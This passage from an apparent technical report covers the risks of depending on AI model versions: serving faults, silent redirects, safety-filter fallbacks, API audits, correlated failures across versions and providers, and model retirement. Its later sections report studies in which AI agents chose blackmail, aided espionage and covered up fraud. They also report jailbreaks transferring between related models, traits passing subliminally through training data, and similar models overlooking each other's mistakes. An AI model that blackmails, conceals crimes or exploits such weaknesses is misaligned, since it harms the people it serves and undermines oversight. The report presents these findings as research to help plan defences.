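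Anthropic tests changes and tries them on a small group first, but these faults still got through. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's server change.

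On 12 September, Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported that the company had found the causes. Customers did not get the full explanation until 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

Using several versions would have given limited protection. The stray characters appeared in Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same days, so a customer that split its work evenly between the two versions of Opus would have had the fault in both halves. In the model of staggered versions, faults like this add to *c*, the probability of a shared fault.

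Splitting the work between hosting companies would have helped more. The second and third faults didn't affect Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The first did, but it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex. A customer running the same snapshot on two platforms is still exposed to any fault in the weights, but can move its work to the other platform if one's serving stack fails.

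### When a different model answers

On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the old preview's dated name to it. Applications that requested gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 then got gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06. In Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) told developers that they didn't need to do anything to get the improved model.

Some developers found their applications no longer worked properly. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer wrote that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Forum complaints don't measure the new model's average performance, but they show why a developer might want to test it before switching.

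The developer who started the thread acknowledged that Google's documentation allowed it to change preview models without notice, but objected that a date in a model's name normally marks a fixed version. Google later redirected the May preview as well, to gemini-2.5-pro, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*

A redirect also puts customers who pinned different versions on the same one. If Google had kept both previews and half their users had stayed on the March one, the version concentration, H, among those users would have been 0.5. With the redirect it was 1, and nobody could stay on the March version while others tried the May one. One developer in the thread would have preferred the old name to stop working, because an outage is easier to notice than a change in behaviour.

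In September 2025, OpenAI tested a system that could pass sensitive or emotional ChatGPT messages to a different model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users could not turn the system off. The Decoder points out that OpenAI had first presented this kind of routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", a narrower group of conversations. Turley's statement is about ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI redirected API customers who had pinned a snapshot.

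### Fallback models in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both using fallback models for risky requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns users of Codex, its coding agent, that a request may go to GPT-5.2 if it looks like a cyberattack, even if the user is doing legitimate security work. At first, OpenAI was still planning to notify users of the switch, according to a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its forum. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes how, by the end of April, Codex displayed a notice and the response log showed which model had answered. After repeated flags, all of an account's requests could go to GPT-5.2 until the user resolved the flags or the restriction ended.

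An AI model's safety filters, and the fallback model that answers blocked requests, can change while the model's name stays the same, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its filters are separate classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that blocks more cyberattacks but also flags more harmless coding requests. When a request is flagged in Anthropic's apps, users get a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. By August 2026, the fallback for blocked biology requests was Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

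API customers have more control. By default, a blocked request returns a refusal, and the customer can choose to have another model retry it. In an example from Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the customer names claude-opus-4-8 as the fallback, and the response shows when the switch has happened. A later option, "default", uses whichever fallback Anthropic recommends for that kind of refusal. This works like an alias, so a customer who pins the main model should name the fallback too.

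These switches can be common. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of the tasks when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 through its general test of AI models. Suppose a bank has Fable 5 approve payments and Opus 4.8 check its decisions. Whenever a classifier blocks Fable 5, Opus 4.8 would both make the decision and check it.

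Many customers could also lose their chosen model at once. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a widely read web page contained text that set off a classifier, every agent that read it could fall back to another model or stop, whatever its user had asked for.

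Cloud companies redirect requests too. Databricks, which offers other companies' models through its own service, gives customers 30 or 90 days to stop using a model before it is retired. If the model's maker allows less time, Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* provides for temporarily redirecting requests to a similar model that costs the same and is backwards compatible. Databricks redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro between 26 March and 7 June 2026. It has scheduled another redirect, from Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash, for 19 November.

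A backwards-compatible replacement accepts the same requests, but it can still give different answers. Databricks documents these redirects, so a customer who reads the retirement list can test the replacement before requests are redirected to it.

### Logging the model that answered

The easiest check is to log the model name returned with each response and compare it with the name in the request. This would have revealed Google's redirect at once. A developer in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* spent hours looking for a mistake in the code before learning that a request for the March preview had returned a response labeled with the May one.

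An application can run this comparison itself and alert someone when the names differ. It should allow for expected differences, because an alias may return the name of the dated snapshot behind it. It should also count refusals and fallbacks separately, since a sudden rise in either can mean the provider has changed a filter.

Comparing model names can't detect a fault in the serving stack. During Anthropic's stray-character fault, Opus 4.1 was still the model answering. The customer has to look at the answers to detect such a fault.

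### Running a fixed test set every day

A customer can send the same prompts to the model each day and count the wrong answers. The prompts should come from the application's real work and have answers that are easy to mark automatically. The customer should send them through the same account, region and cloud platform as the application's requests, because a fault may affect only one account, region or platform.

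Suppose a model normally answers 95% of the test prompts correctly, and the customer wants to notice a fall to 90%. A small test often misses it because the number of wrong answers varies by chance from day to day. If the customer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm each day and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall on the day it happens, a standard approximation gives the number of prompts:

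*prompts = ((2.33 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 231*

The 2.33 comes from the 1% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.05 is the size of the fall. The table gives more exact results for three test sizes.

| Prompts per day | Usual number wrong | Number wrong after the fall | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm per day | Chance of noticing on the first day |
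|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 7 wrong | 1.2% | 23% |
| 250 | 12.5 | 25 | 22 wrong | 0.8% | 77% |
| 500 | 25 | 50 | 38 wrong | 0.8% | 97% |

With 250 prompts, the customer would get about three false alarms a year and have roughly a 95% chance of noticing the fall within two days. These figures assume that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, and that the customer knows the usual 95% rate from many earlier runs. Comparing just one day with another would take about 550 prompts on each day.

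Faults that affect few requests are much harder to detect. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, a model that was normally 95% accurate would still have been about 94.2% accurate. Detecting that drop with the same probability would take about 8,600 prompts a day. A test of single questions would also have missed that follow-up messages kept going to the wrong server.

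If the application searches the web or the company's files, the customer should run some of the prompts with these tools and some without. If only the answers with tools get worse, the cause is probably a tool or the data it retrieved. Saving the retrieved text makes this easier to confirm.

### Comparing the answers statistically

Counting wrong answers doesn't work for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a summary. It also misses changes that leave the score about the same. Gao and colleagues developed a test that compares the text itself without judging whether it is correct.

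The customer sends each prompt several times to a reference version of the model and several times to the API. The test then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. It combines these matches into one number:

*difference = average match within the reference answers + average match within the API answers − 2 × average match between the two groups*

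If both groups come from the same model, an answer should match answers from the other group about as well as answers from its own, so the difference should be close to zero. To check whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the customer can repeatedly mix the two groups, divide them again at random and recalculate the difference. If these random divisions rarely give a difference as large as the original one, the API is probably producing different answers from the reference.

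Gao and colleagues tried this on five models they had altered by lowering the numerical precision or adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-written. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

A harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but it detected switches between some pairs of Llama models only about 75% of the time. The lower rate matters for redirects because the replacement is usually closely related to the requested model.

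They then tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test. On one task, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. All of Together AI's services passed. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together and state that the company saw no results before publication.

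A detectable difference may be harmless. On a set of coding problems, services whose answers differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was moderate. A customer whose test detects a difference should therefore check the quality of the answers before deciding to switch.

The weights of models such as Claude and GPT-6 aren't public, so a customer needs its own reference to check whether a pinned model has changed. It can save several hundred of the model's answers on the day it pins a snapshot and compare later answers with those. This detects changes made after that day, but not faults the snapshot already had.

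Some providers limit what an auditor can measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't report token probabilities or let customers adjust its temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. Gao and colleagues' test still works on this model because it needs only the text. Caching can also distort the results. One company they studied disclosed that it reused stored answers for similar requests, so repeated test prompts might not reach its model.

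*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. It covered three services, eight model configurations and four sets of questions, and used a second method to identify which model was answering. On one service, answers from models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official models' answers on both mathematics and science questions.

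The audit used a 5% false-alarm rate. If it ran every configuration on every set of questions, it ran 32 tests, and one or two would probably have failed by chance. Failures on two separate sets of questions, supported by the second method, are stronger evidence than a single failed test. A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only the sampled questions. A service that passes on mathematics could still be using a different model or filter for legal questions.

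## Testing whether two model versions fail in the same way

A company that divides its work between two versions of a model is protected only if the versions fail on different inputs. It can test this by giving both versions the same tasks and counting how often they fail together.

### Counting joint failures

Suppose a company runs versions A and B on the same 1,000 tasks and gets these results:

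| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| A fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Each version fails 5% of the tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 tasks. They actually fail together on 30, which gives a correlation of:

*(0.03 − 0.05 × 0.05) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.58*

If the company splits its work equally between A and B, two randomly chosen copies run the same version half the time. Assuming that copies of the same version always fail together, the average correlation between copies is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.79. If A and B failed independently, it would be 0.5. The split therefore lowers the correlation by 0.21, less than half the 0.5 reduction that independent versions would give.

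Copies of one version don't always fail together, because models generate text partly at random. The company should therefore run version A twice on the same tasks. If failures in the two runs have a correlation of only 0.75, a second version whose failures have a correlation of 0.58 with A's adds less protection against simultaneous failure than it would if copies of A always failed together.

The correlation can mislead when one version is much worse than the other. Suppose A fails 5% of tasks and B fails 10%, including every task that A fails. The correlation is only 0.69, yet B is useless as a backup for A. A useful second figure is the share of tasks A fails that B also fails. In the first example, this is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

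A small test gives only a rough estimate of the correlation. With 1,000 tasks and the results above, the 95% margin of error is about 0.12. With 100 tasks and the same proportions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to above 0.9.

Mistakes in the answer key make two versions appear to fail together when both are right. If ten of the 30 joint failures came from wrong answers in the key, removing those tasks would lower the correlation from 0.58 to about 0.48. The joint failures are therefore worth checking by hand.

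The tasks should include both routine work and unusual inputs, such as badly formatted documents and messages that have caused trouble before. Two versions that make different mistakes on routine tasks could still share a fault that those tasks don't reveal.

### Successive versions of one model

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to differences between snapshots of the same model. More recent studies allow a rough calculation of how much the failures of successive versions overlap.

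Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, wanted to predict which correct answers a model would lose after an update. They gave old and new versions of small open-weight models the same 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The models had to answer directly, without reasoning first. Their published counts give these correlations:

| Update | Old version wrong | New version wrong | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Correlation |
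|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 2,001 | 1,755 | 1,481 | 1,171 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 1,755 | 1,692 | 1,327 | 990 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 2,049 | 2,067 | 1,790 | 1,412 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 2,174 | 2,120 | 1,886 | 1,536 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 2,120 | 1,694 | 1,477 | 1,197 | 0.41 |

Some counts may be off by a question or two because they rely on rounded accuracy figures.

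These versions share many failures, but far from all. Qwen2.5 failed 74% of the questions that Qwen2 got wrong. It also failed 27% of the questions that Qwen2 got right, although it was more accurate overall. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and failed more than half the questions, so the correlations may not apply to larger models doing work they usually get right.

The overlap also depends on the task. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had solved. On harder mathematics, Mistral 0.3 failed 248 of the 449 problems that version 0.2 had solved, even though its overall score was 1.8 percentage points higher.

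A company might try to use such differences by sending risky requests to the older version. Sheng and Lu tested this in three cases, using a risk measure to choose 10% of the requests. Accuracy clearly improved in only one case, by 1.8 points on a set of just 164 programming problems. In the other two, switching to the older version lost about as many correct answers as it gained, or slightly more. Sheng and Lu also chose the risk measures after seeing the results, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

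Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of newer commercial models the same instructions for grading how well a passage answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They compared the grades with those of human assessors.

With a simple set of instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost very few of the correct grades that Gemini 3.7 Flash had given. The equivalent figure was far higher for the move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini:

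| Update | Judgments that went from right to wrong | Approximate correlation between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% | 0.35 |

The correlations are calculated from the published accuracy and regression rates, with the regression rates taken as shares of all judgments. Yu and colleagues describe these rates as shares of the old model's correct judgments, but that can't be right for GPT-5 mini. Its accuracy was about 21 points lower than GPT-4o mini's 58%, so it must have got wrong more than a third of the judgments the older model got right. Its regression rate of 28.0% is too low to be that share, but as a share of all judgments it equals nearly half of the older model's correct ones.

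A company that kept half its work on Gemini 3.7 Flash and half on 3.8 would have gained almost nothing in this test, since the average correlation between copies would have been about 0.95. Splitting the work between the two GPT models would have made failures much less correlated, but GPT-5 mini gave the right grade only about 37% of the time, so the company would have made many more mistakes.

The instructions also made a large difference. With a more detailed method, in which the model checked each passage against a list of questions, the share of judgments that GPT-5 mini lost fell from 28.0% to 11.5%. For the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the same method raised the share from 4.8% to 11.5%. A correlation measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for an application that uses another.

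Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, and a questionable human grade counts against both versions at once, which probably raises the correlations. Even so, the gap between 0.9 and 0.35 is large enough to show that a later version number is little indication of how different a model is.

None of these studies reports a failure correlation between two dated snapshots of the same commercial model. A customer who wants to rely on two such snapshots failing differently has to measure that correlation.

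### Models from different companies

Using models from two providers protects a company from an outage or a bad update at one of them, but the models may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards. One had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions.

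"Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On Helm, the smaller of the two leaderboards it uses, models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the larger one, run by Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13%.

This measure shows how similar two models' mistakes are when they fail together, not how often they do so. This similarity matters for AI agents. If two payment agents misread a notice, they do more damage when both reverse the same transfers than when one reverses them and the other stops.

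Models from the same provider agreed more on wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On Helm, it went from about 60% to 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only about 5 points. Common origins may have mattered more there because the leaderboard includes many models adapted from other people's.

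Kim and colleagues also found that Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model and an earlier Llama 3.1 text model chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, which fits with Meta having built one from the other. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was more than 99%, so a customer would have gained almost no variety by using both. The researchers knew of no public statement that those two models were related.

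To see how much this could matter in practice, the researchers simulated employers who used AI models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of that gap may be due to applicants being a poor fit for the job rather than to shared mistakes.

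Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. They started from *error consistency*, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with what chance would produce:

*error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

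In the example, versions A and B agree on 960 of 1,000 tasks, and independent versions would agree on 905. Error consistency is therefore (0.960 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.58, the same as the correlation. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model assigns to every option.

They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained only a little of this, and they did not establish the cause.

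Similar mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had models judge written answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model. A company that uses an older version to approve a newer one's work should first check how many of the newer version's known mistakes the older one catches.

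Adding more models brings less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a test in which nine models judged the same 1,000 items. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with an average of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do so on fewer than one. The panel was worth about as much as two independent judges:

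*9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2*

Sheng and Lu found correlations of 0.41 to 0.59 between the small successive versions they tested, which are in the upper part of this range. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that switching to an unrelated model usually helps more than switching to the previous version.

Research on AI-written code supports this. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared twelve models on 224 programming problems. Programs from the same model failed together more often than programs from different models. Combining several models' programs by majority vote still brought less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and no combination did better than the best single model.

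The choice of provider may matter less for the most capable models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. It also found that sharing a provider did not predict correlated errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the others. An unexpected event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so some correlation would appear even if the forecasters had nothing in common. But human forecasters face the same problem, and their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

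*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring independence directly instead of inferring it from vendors' names, and again whenever a model is updated. For a pinned model, the customer should also repeat the test if its daily checks detect that the model has changed despite the pin.

### Attacks and inherited traits

An attacker can turn a shared weakness into a simultaneous failure by sending the same malicious text to many agents. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that attacks which worked reliably on one model transferred more often to models built on the same base than to models built on a different one. Staying on an old version could therefore protect against some attacks but not others.

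A new version isn't always harder to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the attacks tried on all three models succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1.

Versions might also share a weakness because one learned from the other. Researchers have found that a model can sometimes pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect called *subliminal learning*. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats and then asked to continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes starts talking enthusiastically about cats.

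If a developer trains a new version on the old one's output, the new version could pick up an unwanted trait from the old one, and filtering the text for signs of that trait might not prevent this. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), training a student model on a teacher model's output can also affect traits related to the teacher's.

It is unclear how much this matters for commercial models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, one method of fine-tuning. Earlier researchers also found the effect using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. Researchers set up the teachers and students specifically for these experiments, so the results show that one version could pass faults to another this way, but not how often this happens with developers' models.

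### Harmful actions

Wrong answers on a test are a poor proxy for harmful actions by an agent, such as deleting files or threatening someone. In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, tasks at simulated companies. In some scenarios, the model could pursue its assigned goal only by doing something harmful.

According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from different developers sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage, although they would normally refuse harmful requests. In extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to a person's death. Anthropic concluded that the models reached these choices through reasoning, not by misunderstanding the task. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

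Those scenarios set the model against its employer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) instead tested a conflict between the company's interests and the law, and found that agents would cover up fraud and violent crime.

Models from different developers behaved this way under the same pressure, which is a reason to doubt that an older version of one model would be safe from it. Two versions of a model share a developer and much of their training, so they may well respond alike too. However, the scenarios were artificial and left the models few good options. They show that one situation can push many models towards harm, but not how often such situations arise in ordinary work.

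Versions can, however, differ in how often they do harm. If the newest version takes a harmful action in 20% of test scenarios and the previous one does so in 10%, keeping half of a fleet on the previous version reduces the expected number of harmful actions by a quarter. The red-team results for Fable 5 and 5.1 show that neighbouring versions can differ in this way, at least under attack.

The rates don't reveal whether the two versions would cause harm at the same time. Suppose a company tests both on 200 scenarios, and the old version acts harmfully in 20 and the new one in 40:

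| | Scenarios in which both act harmfully | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The old version's 20 scenarios are all among the new version's 40 | 20 | 0.67 |
| The two versions are independent | 4 | 0 |
| The versions never act harmfully in the same scenario | 0 | −0.17 |

In all three cases the rates are 10% and 20%. In the first case, any event that made the old version fail would make the whole fleet fail. In the last, some of the fleet would always behave acceptably and could raise the alarm.

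Developers publish safety reports, called system cards, with many new models, and a customer can use them to see whether the rate of a harmful action has risen or fallen. To calculate the correlation between two versions' failures, the customer needs the results for each scenario, not just the totals. None of the studies described here compares the harmful actions of two adjacent versions scenario by scenario.

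A company can run its own test in a copy of its systems where the agent can't do real damage. For a payments agent, the test scenarios might include a forged instruction from a manager, a transfer that would hide a loss, and a notice that the agent is about to be replaced. The company should run each version through every scenario several times, since a version may behave well on one run and badly on the next.

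Rare behaviour is the hardest to test. If each version acts harmfully in one scenario out of 1,000, a test would need about 50,000 scenarios to produce 50 failures per version, as in the first example. A test needs far fewer scenarios if they are designed to provoke harmful behaviour, but two versions that behave differently in those scenarios might still make the same rare harmful choice in everyday work.

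## Planning for the day a pinned version is withdrawn

When a provider retires a snapshot, every customer still pinned to it has to switch by the same date, and many will move to the replacement the provider recommends. Customers who had chosen different snapshots can end up on the same one within weeks.

Using an alias doesn't necessarily keep an application working after the retirement date. OpenAI is due to shut down the alias gpt-5 and its snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, on 11 December 2026. Applications that request either name will have to switch to another model.

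### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get much less, perhaps two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for every publicly released model.

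These promises can change. In June 2026, OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would withdraw gpt-image-1.5. In early August, its *Deprecations* page did not yet include image models in the three-month group. By mid-November it did, and OpenAI had just given three months' notice for gpt-image-2.

OpenAI doesn't always keep to its minimum either. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would stop on 14 January 2027, three months later. These are general-purpose models, so the six-month minimum should apply. Two weeks before that announcement, OpenAI had given six months' notice for gpt-5.1. On its deprecation page, OpenAI hasn't explained the shorter notice or cited a safety or compliance concern. A customer complained on OpenAI's forum that the January shutdown came "without required notice", but the thread had no replies by 23 November.

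Anthropic has kept its promise, but only narrowly. Its last five retirement notices, from December 2025 to September 2026, gave customers 60 to 62 days. Earlier notices were longer, at 189 days for Claude Opus 3 in 2025 and 114 days for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

People who use a model in a chat app may get much less notice of its withdrawal than API customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it was removing GPT-4o, but left the API unchanged. It had removed GPT-4o before, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back after some subscribers asked for more time.

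### How long a snapshot lasts

The table gives the notice and lifetime of eight snapshots. Some of the shutdown dates are still scheduled and could change.

| Snapshot | Released | Notice given | Shutdown | Days of notice | Lifetime in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 29 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 21 |
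| o3-2025-04-16 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 20 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 16 |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 182 | 17 |
| claude-opus-4-20250514 | 22 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 | 13 |
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 | 12 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 | 14 |

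The date in a snapshot's name isn't always its release date. Claude Opus 4's snapshot name includes the date 14 May 2025, but the AWS News Blog's *Introducing Claude 4 in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced its general availability on 22 May.

The three Claude snapshots lasted 12 to 14 months, and the five OpenAI snapshots lasted 16 to 29 months. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* tells users to expect a similar lifespan, since the company has deprecated most of its models about a year after release.

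A customer gets less time than this if it adopts a model late. Suppose a snapshot lasts 12 months and a company wants to be off it two weeks before retirement. If the company pins the snapshot three months after release, it gets about eight and a half months of use. If it waits six months, it gets only about five and a half, and then has to test and adopt another model.

### Why providers retire models

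Anthropic retires models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones, and also cites the work of maintaining them. It acknowledges that customers who value a particular model have to switch to another and that researchers can no longer repeat or extend studies of it. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but customers can't count on regaining access when they plan.

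OpenAI gave different reasons in an April 2026 email to customers, saying it wanted to "improve reliability and simplify model selection". The email is reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One customer replied that losing a model they had relied on for years made their applications less reliable, and others were upset about losing versions they had spent a long time fine-tuning.

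A year earlier, OpenAI's Ted Sanders had explained why the company was in no hurry to retire o3-mini. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that every new model would be worse at some tasks, especially when developers had written their prompts around an older model's quirks. OpenAI didn't want to make developers change models "every few months whether they want to or not". It scheduled o3-mini's shutdown for 23 October 2026, almost 21 months after the date in the snapshot's name.

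For these reasons, providers are unlikely to keep many old versions running for the sake of diversity. Each extra version uses the provider's computing capacity and staff time, while the protection from a spread of versions goes to its customers.

### Shared deadlines and shared replacements

OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for all four models that stop on 14 January 2027. Suppose a group of customers splits its work equally among GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Its version concentration, H, is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If all these customers follow the recommendation, H rises to 1.

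If only half the customers follow OpenAI's advice and the rest split equally between two other models, H is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, so the customers are still more concentrated than before.

The shutdown on 11 December 2026 brings a similar change. OpenAI recommends gpt-6.1-sol to users of gpt-5, gpt-5-pro, o3 and o3-pro, with a "pro" setting for those moving from the two pro models. It recommends gpt-6.1-terra to users of gpt-5-mini and gpt-6-luna to users of gpt-5-nano. If customers were evenly split between the six models and all followed this advice, H would rise from 0.17 to 0.50.

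A shared deadline and a shared replacement create different risks. If thousands of companies switch to gpt-6-luna on 14 January, any obvious problem with it will affect them all that day. Companies that switch in October or November can find the problem and warn the rest. But a latent fault triggered in March would affect all of them, whenever they switched, because they would all be using gpt-6-luna by then.

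Customers who move early can end up on a different model from those who move later if the provider changes its recommendation in between. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended gpt-5.6-sol for customers leaving gpt-5 and o3. By November, it recommended gpt-6.1-sol. If half of these customers had followed the August advice and half the November advice, H among them would be 0.5 instead of 1. However, both models belong to the same line and may share many faults.

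In an earlier change of the same kind, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended gpt-5.5 as the replacement for gpt-4-turbo in June 2026, and gpt-5.6-sol by August. A customer who wants to know which models others have moved to therefore has to check past recommendations as well as the current one.

The recommended replacement may not last long either. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the speech-transcription snapshot gpt-4o-mini-transcribe-2025-03-20 on 20 January 2027, and recommended the December 2025 snapshot of the same model. In August, it announced that it would withdraw the December snapshot on 26 February 2027. A customer who followed the first recommendation would gain 37 days.

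Fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, stop working on the same day as the model they are based on, so a customer's own version of GPT-4.1 will stop on 14 January. From 6 January, existing customers won't be able to start new training through OpenAI's self-service system. Companies whose fine-tuned models behaved differently from one another may then all have to use the same standard model.

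### Other hosts, dedicated capacity and downloaded weights

A model can have different retirement dates in different places. The table shows this for GPT-4.1.

| Where customers use GPT-4.1 | Last date | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 1 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 | gpt-6-luna |
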